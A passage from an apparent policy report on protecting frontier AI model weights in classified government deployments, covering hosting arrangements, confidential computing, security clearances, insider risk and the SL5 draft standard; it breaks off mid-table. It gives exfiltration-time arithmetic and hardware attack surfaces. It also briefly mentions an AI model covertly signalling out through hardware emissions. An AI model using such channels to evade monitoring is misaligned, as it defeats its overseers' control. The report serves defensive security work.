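### What can come back

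Anthropic receives very little information from the classified side, and what it does receive is customer feedback. According to the District Court, Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts, and the monitor cannot intervene. The company's limits on military use were purely contractual because it had no technical way to enforce them.

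This isolation both helps and hurts the security of the weights. Hackers who break into Anthropic cannot reach the classified copy through a maintenance connection, because there isn't one. But Anthropic cannot watch that copy for signs of theft. It can limit outgoing data and investigate strange access requests on its own systems, but on a classified system it depends on the host to do both and to tell it if something goes wrong.

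### Who runs the machines

Deployments differ mainly in who has administrative control. The table shows who, other than the developer, could copy the weights on the classified system. The developer keeps its own copies in every case.

| Arrangement | Example | Who runs the machines | Who could copy the weights there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider's classified region | Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 | The cloud provider | The provider's administrators |
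| The customer's own computer | OpenAI's o3 on Venado | The customer | The customer's administrators |
| A sealed server on the customer's premises | Gemini on Cirrascale's server | The customer or a hosting company | Nobody at the site, if the hardware protection works |
| An integrator's platform | Claude through Palantir and Amazon | The integrator and its cloud provider | The cloud provider's administrators, and the integrator's if it receives the files |

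### Classified cloud regions

Microsoft launched the first well-known air-gapped deployment of a language model in May 2024. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the company had spent 18 months on it and overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, ran in an air-gapped cloud on a network that only the US government could use. About 10,000 people could in theory access it. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet.

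The model was static by design, so it could read files but not learn from them. Microsoft presented this as a way to keep secrets from entering the model and reappearing in answers to other users. The service was already live and answering questions when it was announced, but the intelligence community still had to test and accredit it.

OpenAI developed GPT-4, but Microsoft installed and operated this copy. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also has isolated regions for Secret and Top Secret work, where it can host other developers' models. Both companies host commercial copies of these models too, so a classified region adds another copy without adding a new company that the developer has to trust. It does add a separate group of administrators, whom the cloud provider employs and the developer probably doesn't choose.

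Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. This is compatible with Microsoft's claim if Amodei counts only developers that deploy their own models, because a cloud company with rights to a model can deploy it in a classified environment without the developer operating anything there.

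### Hardware on the customer's premises

OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put a reasoning model on Venado, a computer that Los Alamos owns. The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported in August that o3 was running on Venado's Nvidia chips on a classified network. Researchers would use it to study, among other things, how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

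The lab's administrators are best placed to copy o3 there, and they also look after information that the government values much more. Vox describes a robotic library in the same computing complex, where magnetic tapes hold nuclear data too sensitive for any accessible network. Protecting that data gives the lab strong reasons to control who enters and what leaves, and those controls also protect OpenAI's weights.

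Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several of the lab's unclassified projects. This is one reason the lab planned two new AI supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less classified science. If OpenAI's models go on both, there will be two more sets of weights to protect, at different levels of security.

Google sells a standard product, the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, to customers who want the hardware on their own premises. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the customer hosts, controls and manages the system, which needs no connection to Google. Google Cloud announced in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that a hosted version could serve Secret and Top Secret intelligence work, and Top Secret defense work. In May 2025, Google announced that the product and a smaller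 air-gapped appliance had since received authorization at IL6, the Secret level (Palmer, 2025).

These authorizations cover the cloud system as a whole and don't show which agencies run Gemini on it or how many copies of the weights exist. Google Cloud says the product can range from one server to hundreds of racks. Each separate installation that runs Gemini on site needs its own copy of the weights.

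### Integrators' platforms

Claude reached classified users through a longer chain of companies. In November 2024, Palantir announced that defense and intelligence customers could use Claude on its AI platform. The model ran through Amazon SageMaker, a service for operating AI models. The press release described the environment as Palantir's own, accredited at IL6 and supported by AWS. That description is further evidence that Anthropic did not hold the authorization for Claude's classified use.

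Anthropic supplied the model, AWS hosted it, Palantir built it into its software, and the government sent it questions. It is less clear how many of the four could copy the weights. In a managed service like SageMaker, the cloud provider can keep the model files to itself and give the integrator only an address for queries. Palantir's administrators would then have little more access to the weights than ordinary users. But according to the undisputed account in court, Anthropic's role was to provide the model to the department "or to a primary defense contractor", so a contractor may have received the files.

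CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to large developers, wants to enter this market. On July 30, 2026, it announced a plan with Leidos, a defense contractor, to run its cloud in SCIFs, the facilities accredited for the most sensitive intelligence information. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), CoreWeave would supply the AI platform, and Leidos would handle accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and integration with the agencies' work.

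The companies plan to offer training as well as the use of finished models, and to link the central cloud with disconnected units in the field, but they have not yet signed the definitive agreements. Copies in the field would be harder to protect than copies in a SCIF, because an enemy could capture the hardware. CoreWeave had more than a gigawatt of active power in early 2026, and The Next Web expects the classified part to be a tiny fraction of that, mainly because few places are accredited to hold the racks.

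The plan also shows how a supplier can separate its classified and commercial operations. CoreWeave has contracts with Anthropic and Meta for ordinary computing capacity. Its classified racks would have cleared staff, no connection to the public internet and a contractor in charge of accreditation. The plan as announced would not change security at the commercial data centers where Anthropic and Meta rent chips.

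### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI took a different approach to classified deployment in its late February 2026 agreement with the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company will deploy its models only in the cloud and not on edge devices, which are computers in the field such as those in drones or vehicles. The company will also run its own "safety stack", the software around the model that checks how people use it, and will run and update the classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers will stay involved.

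OpenAI designed these conditions to prevent its technology from being used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The ban on edge devices, for example, is meant to make fully autonomous weapons impossible, since these would need a model on board. As a side benefit, the ban helps protect OpenAI's weights, because a captured drone would not contain them.

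The other conditions have mixed effects on the risk of theft. OpenAI should know more about what happens around its classified copy than Anthropic does about its own, and OpenAI's staff might notice suspicious activity. But more people work close to the model, and the updated classifiers need a regular route into the system. OpenAI does not explain how it will check on use across an air gap. It would be simplest for its cleared employees to read the results inside the classified environment.

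OpenAI says these safeguards are stronger than those in any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but the court record supports one part of the comparison, that Anthropic had no technical control over Claude Gov after delivery. The contract language that OpenAI published covers lawful use, surveillance and weapons, but not theft of the weights.

The agreement is also narrower than its title suggests, since OpenAI wrote in a March update that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. "Cloud only" describes this deployment but not all of OpenAI's government work, because o3 was already running on another department's classified supercomputer. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing The New York Times, noted that when the two sides signed, OpenAI was not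 yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

### The eight agreements of May 2026 and what followed

In May the War Department extended classified work to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS. The department says all eight are to provide resources for deploying their products on both IL6 and IL7 networks. The public cloud rules do not define IL7, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as the level for Top Secret and other highly sensitive information.

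The announcement gave no dates. Breaking Defense wrote that the department had approved all eight companies' AI for these networks, but DefenseScoop said it was unclear whether all of them had full authorization or some were still on a fast track toward it. The department did not answer DefenseScoop's questions. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the department wanted a diversity of suppliers because the dispute with Anthropic had shown the danger of depending on one partner.

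Having more suppliers also puts more sets of weights on classified networks, although not all of them need protection from theft. Some of the new suppliers offer open models, whose weights are public. Others, such as Microsoft and AWS, mainly provide infrastructure, so they guard copies of other companies' models as well as any models of their own.

There is little public evidence of actual deployment since then, and it is mostly indirect. Vincent reported in September that the department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. That work presumably went to other developers' models, whose weights would then be on classified networks too. She also reported early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Like Claude Gov, these versions give the developer a second model to store and protect.

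Other news from the same months provides little evidence about classified networks. The department added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil at the end of August after months of security testing, but Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it was approved for unclassified work. Google had authorized classified infrastructure well before the May agreements, which makes a Gemini deployment plausible but doesn't confirm one. The court cites press reports that the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 despite the government's ban, but these reports don't establish whether the agency has its own copy of the weights.

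### Hiding weights from the machine's operator

A developer whose model runs on someone else's hardware has its own reason to protect the weights, since the operator might be careless or employ a spy. Confidential computing addresses this with chips that hide a program and its data from whoever runs the machine.

The developer can encrypt model weights before they leave its systems. When the machine that will run the model starts, its chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The result is called an attestation. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. It releases the key to the weights only if the fingerprints match. The machine then decrypts the weights inside a protected area. The hardware encrypts this area or blocks other software,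 including the operator's own, from reading it.

The same check can keep both the developer's and the customer's secrets from the host. In a system Google Cloud describes, the user's program verifies that the server is running authorized software in a protected environment before sending it encrypted prompts, which no other server can read.

Cirrascale's commercial Gemini server is a Dell machine with eight Nvidia chips, owned by either Cirrascale or the customer. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the full model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Tampering with the protection causes the machine to shut down and be marked as compromised, and it must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. VentureBeat concludes that even a customer with physical possession of the server cannot extract the weights.

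These claims come from the seller of a product that was entering preview in April 2026, not from a test by a skilled attacker. Driggers also did not explain how a fully disconnected server gets its model back after a power cut. If the server keeps an encrypted copy on disk, the protection depends on where the key is kept. Otherwise, someone has to deliver the model again.

Google needs this protection because it doesn't control the hardware, whether or not the customer has classified information. Government agencies are one of several markets for sealed servers. Driggers named banks first among the interested customers, and also mentioned drug discovery, medical data, public research and countries whose laws keep data within their borders. The protective measures address weight security more directly than anything in the authorization rules does, because they exist to stop people from taking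 the model.

An attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is free of flaws. If the approved program has a bug that lets an attacker read its memory, the attacker can get the weights even though they are inside the protected area. The developer and the customer must also trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, because a flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key could make a false attestation look genuine.

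A foreign intelligence service that obtained a server could open it in a laboratory and try to read the signals it gives off or sends between its components. Self-disabling hardware makes this harder, but nobody has shown publicly that it would stop a well-funded state that can ruin several machines while it learns. RAND's 2024 study assigned such attacks to the more capable grades of attacker.

The developer would normally run the key server itself so that it could refuse keys to suspicious machines, but it can't do this remotely for an air-gapped machine. Someone has to bring the key or a key server into the classified facility, and that person or device becomes a new target. Agencies also want control over everything on their networks, so they may hesitate to accept a sealed machine that they can't fully inspect and that can disable itself.

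Researchers have also proposed a more specialized secure module built only to hold weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. The paper describes the module as something to "design and build", so it is a research goal and not yet a product.

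The idea resembles the hardware security modules that banks use for cryptographic keys. These modules use a key on request but never release it. A weight module would likewise accept a prompt and return an answer, with no command for reading out the weights. It would be much harder to build, because a key is tiny, while a large model takes up terabytes and may need many chips that constantly exchange data. All of those chips and the connections between them would have to be inside the protected boundary.

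Even a perfect module would protect only the weights inside it. Users could still train an imitation model on its answers, and the developer's own copies of the weights would be no safer unless the developer also used the technology on its own systems.

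## Security clearances for staff and facilities

An air gap forces a thief to rely on people who already have access, so the safety of a classified copy depends heavily on how the government selects those people. It does this through security clearances, which apply to a person or a company, whereas an authorization applies to a system. This difference matters for the third and fourth premises because an authorization stops at the system's boundary, while an employee who has passed a government investigation is still vetted after returning to the developer's own offices.

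### How a person gets a clearance

Individuals cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. According to a RAND report on federal vetting, applicants must need classified information for their official duties and have a government agency as sponsor. For a developer's employee, the need comes from a classified contract, and the employer submits the request once it has its own clearance. The employee must normally be a US citizen. The industrial security rules, which govern how contractors handle classified information, also require companies to request as few clearances as they can and not to build up a reserve of cleared staff.

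The applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then checks the answers against police, credit and other records. For Top Secret clearances, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them.

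An adjudicator weighs the results under 13 national guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence and money problems. The adjudicator has to judge the whole person, so an unfavorable finding does not automatically disqualify anyone. Some information requires another approval in addition to the clearance. The government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* gives Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of intelligence material, as an example.

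Cleared people then enter continuous vetting, in which automated checks alert the agency to events such as an arrest or a large new debt. This vetting has largely replaced reinvestigating people every five or ten years.

A Top Secret clearance now takes an average of 243 days, including 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication, according to government and industry committee figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a job site for cleared workers. For a Secret clearance, investigation takes 59 days and adjudication takes 117.

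Other published figures are lower, mostly because they measure something different. The table adds contractor figures from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) and government-wide figures from the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* and *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*. The targets come from a vendor's guide, USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*.

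| What the figure measures | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Average contractor case, newest figures | 176 days for the two main stages | 243 days |
| Fastest 90% of contractor cases, late 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Fastest 90% of cases across the executive branch | 92 days | 205 days |
| Investigation alone, fastest 90%, early 2026 | 44 days | 57 days |
| Government target | 40 days | 75 days |

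The executive-branch figures include a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026), so they are a poor guide for a company. None of the numbers is very reliable. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a blog post from another job site, cites a December 2025 Government Accountability Office review that found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate and a third of the data off by more than 20%.

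Investigations have become faster, and DCSA's open cases fell from about 259,000 in mid-2024 to about 100,000 in early 2026. A developer can still expect to wait around six months for a Secret clearance and eight for Top Secret. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concluded that existing hiring and clearance procedures could not bring outside AI experts into government quickly enough in a crisis.

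### How a company gets a clearance

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can work with classified information. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency applies them for the Department of Defense and many other agencies. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which must have a real need for access and be organized under US law. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official who runs its insider threat program must each obtain a personal clearance. The company must also train its cleared staff and report suspicious contacts.

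DCSA then looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company states on a form whether foreign persons own 5% or more of any class of its shares, whether non-citizens sit on its board, and how much it owes to or earns from foreign sources. Foreign money does not rule a company out, but the remedies become stricter as the investor's power increases:

- If the investor cannot appoint a director, the board may only have to pass a resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters.
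- If the investor has a seat on the board but not control, the company signs a security control agreement and adds cleared outside directors.
- If the investor controls the company, it may have to hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens under a proxy agreement. A special security agreement lets it keep more influence, but can restrict the company's access to Top Secret and other especially sensitive information.

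The test is whether a foreign interest could access classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Whether an investor could access the model weights is a separate question, although an investor excluded from management would probably find all three harder.

A company can also put its classified work in a subsidiary. The parent must then either hold a clearance at the same level or formally give up access to the subsidiary's classified information. A developer that chose the second option could serve customers with classified work through a small cleared subsidiary and leave its research organization entirely outside the clearance rules.

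A facility clearance does not by itself allow a company to keep classified documents in its offices. Some cleared companies keep none because their staff work only at government sites. Others need approved safes or rooms, and intelligence material requires a SCIF, an accredited room built to resist eavesdropping. Thornton Tomasetti's *Preparing for Government Classified Work* (2026) warns that companies often plan secure space too late and then pay for an expensive conversion. The firm, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, considers staffing a bigger obstacle than facilities and describes companies that have a contract and a facility but too few cleared staff to do the work.

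### Cleared staff at AI developers

Little is public about how many cleared people the leading developers employ. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War provides for cleared engineers and safety researchers, but OpenAI gives no numbers. Anthropic has advertised a national security policy job for someone who has, or had within the past two years, a Top Secret clearance and access to intelligence material. That job involves turning research on threats into policy proposals, so the advertisement gives little information about the engineers who handle weights.

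OpenAI and Anthropic have also recruited former government officials. Constantin reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic's advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. The company has also hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. These people know how foreign services recruit, and they can use that knowledge even if their clearances are no longer active.

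The evidence that Google and xAI have cleared staff is indirect. Google's air-gapped cloud is authorized at Secret and Top Secret, which requires cleared operators, but those operators could work for a partner. Engadget reports that xAI signed a deal to put Grok on classified systems. Its parent company, SpaceX, has launched US spy satellites for years and must have many cleared employees, though it is unclear how many work on AI. No figures are available on how long staff at any of the four developers wait for clearances.

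The number of cleared staff is probably small. The rules discourage unnecessary clearance requests, and a developer like Anthropic, whose role ended when it delivered the model, needs few people for classified work.

### How many researchers could not readily get one

Non-citizens can sometimes get a limited authorization, up to Secret, if they have rare expertise that the government urgently needs. This is not a realistic option for most foreign researchers.

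As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. This is the best available figure, but it overstates the share of non-citizens because it includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans with foreign degrees.

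About half of all foreign-born US residents are citizens. If the same were true of the 70% of leading AI researchers who are foreign-born, 35% of leading researchers would be non-citizens. But AI researchers tend to be young and to have arrived recently, so fewer of them are probably citizens. If only a fifth of the foreign-born researchers were, 56% of leading researchers would be non-citizens. Between a third and somewhat more than half of frontier AI researchers therefore probably could not readily get a clearance. This estimate assumes that the big developers resemble the wider field, which is hard to check because they do not publish their employees' nationalities. Some naturalized citizens would also face delays, because close relatives abroad raise questions about foreign influence.

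### Who may touch the weights

A clearance determines who may see classified information, but the developer decides separately who may access its development copies of the model, and the two groups need not overlap.

An engineer who runs the storage system for a developer's newest models may be able to read and copy every file without ever having worked on a government contract. If the developer wins a classified contract, obtains a facility clearance and sends ten cleared engineers to work at an agency, she keeps the same access and nobody from the government investigates her. The company can't properly request a clearance for her, because her work doesn't involve classified information. If a foreign intelligence service offers her money or threatens her parents abroad, the government's continuous vetting will not detect this, because she is not enrolled.

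The government has examined the finances and foreign contacts of her ten colleagues, but some of them may have no account on the storage system. The developer could therefore satisfy every clearance rule even if the person best placed to steal its weights had passed only an ordinary background check.

A criminal case at OpenAI shows that uncleared staff can be a danger, though it does not involve model weights. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a court filing says he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. As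 a foreign national, he could not easily have obtained a clearance, but he did not need one to work at the company. OpenAI says its main code repository, which many employees could search, does not contain the weights.

The government can restrict access to models without using clearances. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Just Security notes that the department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation, but could impose similar controls on another developer's models.

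The government's planned reviews of new models may bring a milder restriction. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review during which a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on which employees could use it. The logs and limits would apply to people based on their access to the model, which is much closer to what weight security needs than a rule about classified documents.

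### A private version of the clearance system

Developers could also do their own vetting of the people who handle weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, proposes personnel rules meant to come as close to government clearances as a private company can. Under these rules, the developer gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, according to how much access it offers to the most important models and the infrastructure around them.

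| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Nondisclosure agreement, periodic criminal record checks, new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same kinds of agreement and monitoring as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company, new screening every 13 months |

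At every level, employees fill in a "Private SF-86". It resembles the government's form, but the company may check the answers only against sources it can legally access. The company repeats the screening whenever someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring turns up a warning sign.

SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Two authorized people must also be present in the secured areas at all times, and anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort.

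Under these rules, the storage engineer would be a custodian. The company would interview her and her references, monitor her work on the system, and require her to report foreign contacts. She could no longer copy the weights by herself. The last rule helps most because it works even if the vetting misses something. A spy who left a foreign contact off a form would still have to recruit or deceive a second person to get the weights out.

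Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited". A company cannot search intelligence files to see whether an applicant's old classmate works for a foreign intelligence service. Lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime, while someone who lies on a private form will usually only lose a job. They say developers may need the government's help to vet people well enough for SL5, which could come through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers. They leave open whether private vetting could be sufficient.

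### Whether classified contracts can fill the gap

Staff clearances are the strongest link between classified work and weight security. Only a few people should be able to copy the development weights, so a developer could choose them from staff who also do classified work. The government would then have investigated these custodians and would continue to check on them. The guidelines for granting clearances suit this purpose well, because someone a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail is a danger to both weights and secrets. Cleared managers could also receive classified warnings about spies who target the company.

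The link depends on the developer's choice, however, because no clearance rule requires a company to pick cleared staff as custodians. The ban on building up a reserve of cleared employees also means that each cleared custodian must have genuine classified work to do. Engineers who build special government models and need classified feedback on them might meet this condition, but a clearance would be harder to justify for someone who only maintains storage. Even a full investigation leaves some risk, since cleared insiders have leaked large amounts of secret material.

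Government vetting may also become available without a classified contract. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The help they may offer includes "assisting with personnel vetting." The memorandum does not require a classified contract, but it does not promise vetting to any company or explain how foreign staff would be treated. If the partnerships work, developers will have much less need to take on classified work to get better vetting.

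State law makes it harder for companies to vet staff themselves. When a California employer uses an outside firm to investigate an employee, it must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois as an unsolved problem.

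Developers would lose a large part of their research staff under a citizens-only rule for everyone who works with weights. The rule could also be illegal, because federal law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over many permanent residents and refugees unless a law or a government contract requires it. Developers would lose far fewer people if the rule applied only to the few who can copy weights. Most researchers need to run experiments on a model, which they can do through software that doesn't give them the files.

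Just Security argues that even for these jobs, companies should look at a person's contacts and conduct before nationality. There is a precedent in arms export rules, which allow some foreign employees to receive controlled technical data after screening for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. Screening this way is fairer to foreign-born staff and probably more secure, since a citizen with large debts may be easier for a hostile state to recruit than a foreigner with no ties to one. But a company without access to intelligence files will find it hard to verify someone's contacts in another country, and may fall back on nationality because it is easy to check.

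Relying on government clearances could expose a developer to political retaliation. Open Casebook, an online collection of law school materials, describes recent executive actions that revoked clearances to punish lawyers, civil servants and political appointees. If all the custodians of a developer's weights needed clearances, an administration in a dispute with the company could remove the people who run its most important systems by revoking their clearances. Anthropic's exclusion from defense work in 2026 makes this a practical concern. A developer could limit the risk by using government vetting as one source of information and making the final decision about access to its weights itself.

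## How classified-system rules compare with what protecting weights from states requires

Officials wrote the rules on authorization, isolated networks and clearances to protect government information. The first premise is that these rules also protect model weights from a determined state, which may be true. Checking this on paper requires comparing the rules with a separate list of what such protection would take.

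The most detailed public list of requirements for protecting weights from states is the draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that wants developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026. Its contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former NSA cybersecurity director, who do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

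The draft uses controls from the NIST catalog, as FedRAMP does. It has 43, about a tenth as many as FedRAMP High, because it is an overlay on existing baselines and because this version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

### The attack the draft plans for

Thiergart and colleagues plan for attacks comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. The attackers can also use infrastructure and secret access that their state has built over decades.

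The draft is mainly for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more value from running its best model internally than from selling access to it, and rival states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model. The draft therefore also protects research software, the data that goes into models (which an attacker could poison), and the models' outputs (which an attacker could use for distillation). The developer decides which models are capable enough to need this protection, and the draft calls these "covered models."

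Governments set baselines according to the harm a breach would cause, so even a High rating does not specify how large an attack the system should withstand.

### Enclaves inside an isolated network

The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can link several sites, including city offices, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

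This network contains weight enclaves, the only places that hold the weights of covered models. Any job that reads the weights directly, including training, answering queries and studying a model's internal workings, runs in an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network link joins two enclaves directly. Staff would have to carry encrypted drives to move a full set of weights from one enclave to another.

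Suppose a researcher wants to change how a covered model trains. She can write the new code on the outer network and try it on a less sensitive model there. She cannot open an interactive coding session inside the enclave, because the draft prohibits such sessions. The code has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, which the enclave's machines check before running the code. An intruder who takes over her computer can submit malicious code, but has to get it through testing and signing before it can run near the weights.

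The same division applies to research by AI systems. A covered model can design experiments and write the code for them, but the experiments run in confined environments outside the enclave.

### How long a full copy would take to leave

The draft, like RAND's SL4 list, calls for a hardware limit on outgoing data, which it places at the edge of each enclave. The SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* says this limit should prevent theft of the weights even if nobody detects the attempt. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the permitted transfer rate.

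Assume a model has one trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes. The file is then two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second (a fast data-center link with no limit) | Under 3 minutes |
| 160 megabits per second | 28 hours |
| 8 megabits per second | 23 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

The developer cannot set the limit as low as it likes, because the model's answers leave by the same route. Suppose 100,000 copies of the model are doing research, and each writes 50 tokens per second at about four bytes per token. Together they produce 160 megabits per second. A limit high enough to let all of this out would also let a thief take the weights in 28 hours.

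The SL5 Task Force suggests processing outputs inside the enclave first, for example by removing the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. If reasoning makes up 95% of the text, a limit of 8 megabits per second is enough, and copying all the weights at that rate would take 23 days.

These times assume that the thief uses the entire link. A thief who hid in normal traffic and used only 1% of the 8-megabit link would need more than six years. Compressing each parameter from two bytes to half a byte would cut the time by three-quarters, with some loss of model quality. If four enclaves held the same weights, a thief with access to all of them could also save time by taking a quarter from each.

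The draft does not set a number for the limit. Each developer would choose its own based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The method works only if the necessary outputs are much smaller than the model. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls.

### Walls, shielding and chips

Physical security is needed to stop someone from walking out with a drive, which a bandwidth limit cannot do. For this, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the construction of SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in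 the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers.

The rooms also need protection against emanations, the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. A spy with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct information from them. The government calls this problem and its countermeasures TEMPEST. Metal shielding keeps the signals inside the room, and special power equipment stops information from leaking through variations in the electricity supply. The rules also ban wireless devices.

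For machines that process covered models, the draft adds shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The racks provide a second barrier if the room's shielding fails. They also address the unusual risk that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

Experts disagree about whether such shielding is worth the money. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extended RAND's scale from weights to research secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop and interviews. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether shielding was necessary or cost-effective, while most of those from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. The doubters may know less about how spies use emanations, since much of that knowledge is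 secret, but they may also know better what else the money could buy. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include how much shielding the racks need and whether enclaves should be separate racks, rooms or buildings.

The draft also requires changes to the accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. An accelerator normally works under the control of a host, a general-purpose computer whose software can often read the accelerator's memory. Under the draft, the accelerator itself controls access:

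1. Data reaches the accelerator in encrypted form.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory.
3. It decrypts the data and does the computation.
4. It encrypts the results, then lets the host back in.

Under a stricter form of confidential computing, which current products do not fully provide, an attacker who has taken over the host would see only encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's processor, and that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

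Even if each program is signed, an attacker who controls the host might run several approved operations in an unusual order that leaks the weights, although each operation is harmless by itself. The accelerator could enforce an approved sequence, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the developer could combine operations into larger blocks and verify that these don't leak. It is an open question whether either method is practical for training.

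### What IL6 and SCIF rules supply

Thiergart and colleagues write that the complete standard will build on IL6, and they promise a detailed mapping between the two in future revisions. The latest edition found, which the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated on June 4, is still version 0.1 and does not include the mapping. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online tool, also starts from IL6 and adds controls, but some of its options are placeholders. The mapping will also need updated sources, because the draft cites the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253 rather than the newer one, CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022).

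No official mapping exists, so any comparison is provisional. The one below compares the draft's main requirements with the closest rules for IL6 systems and SCIFs.

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Closest government rule | Match |
|---|---|---|
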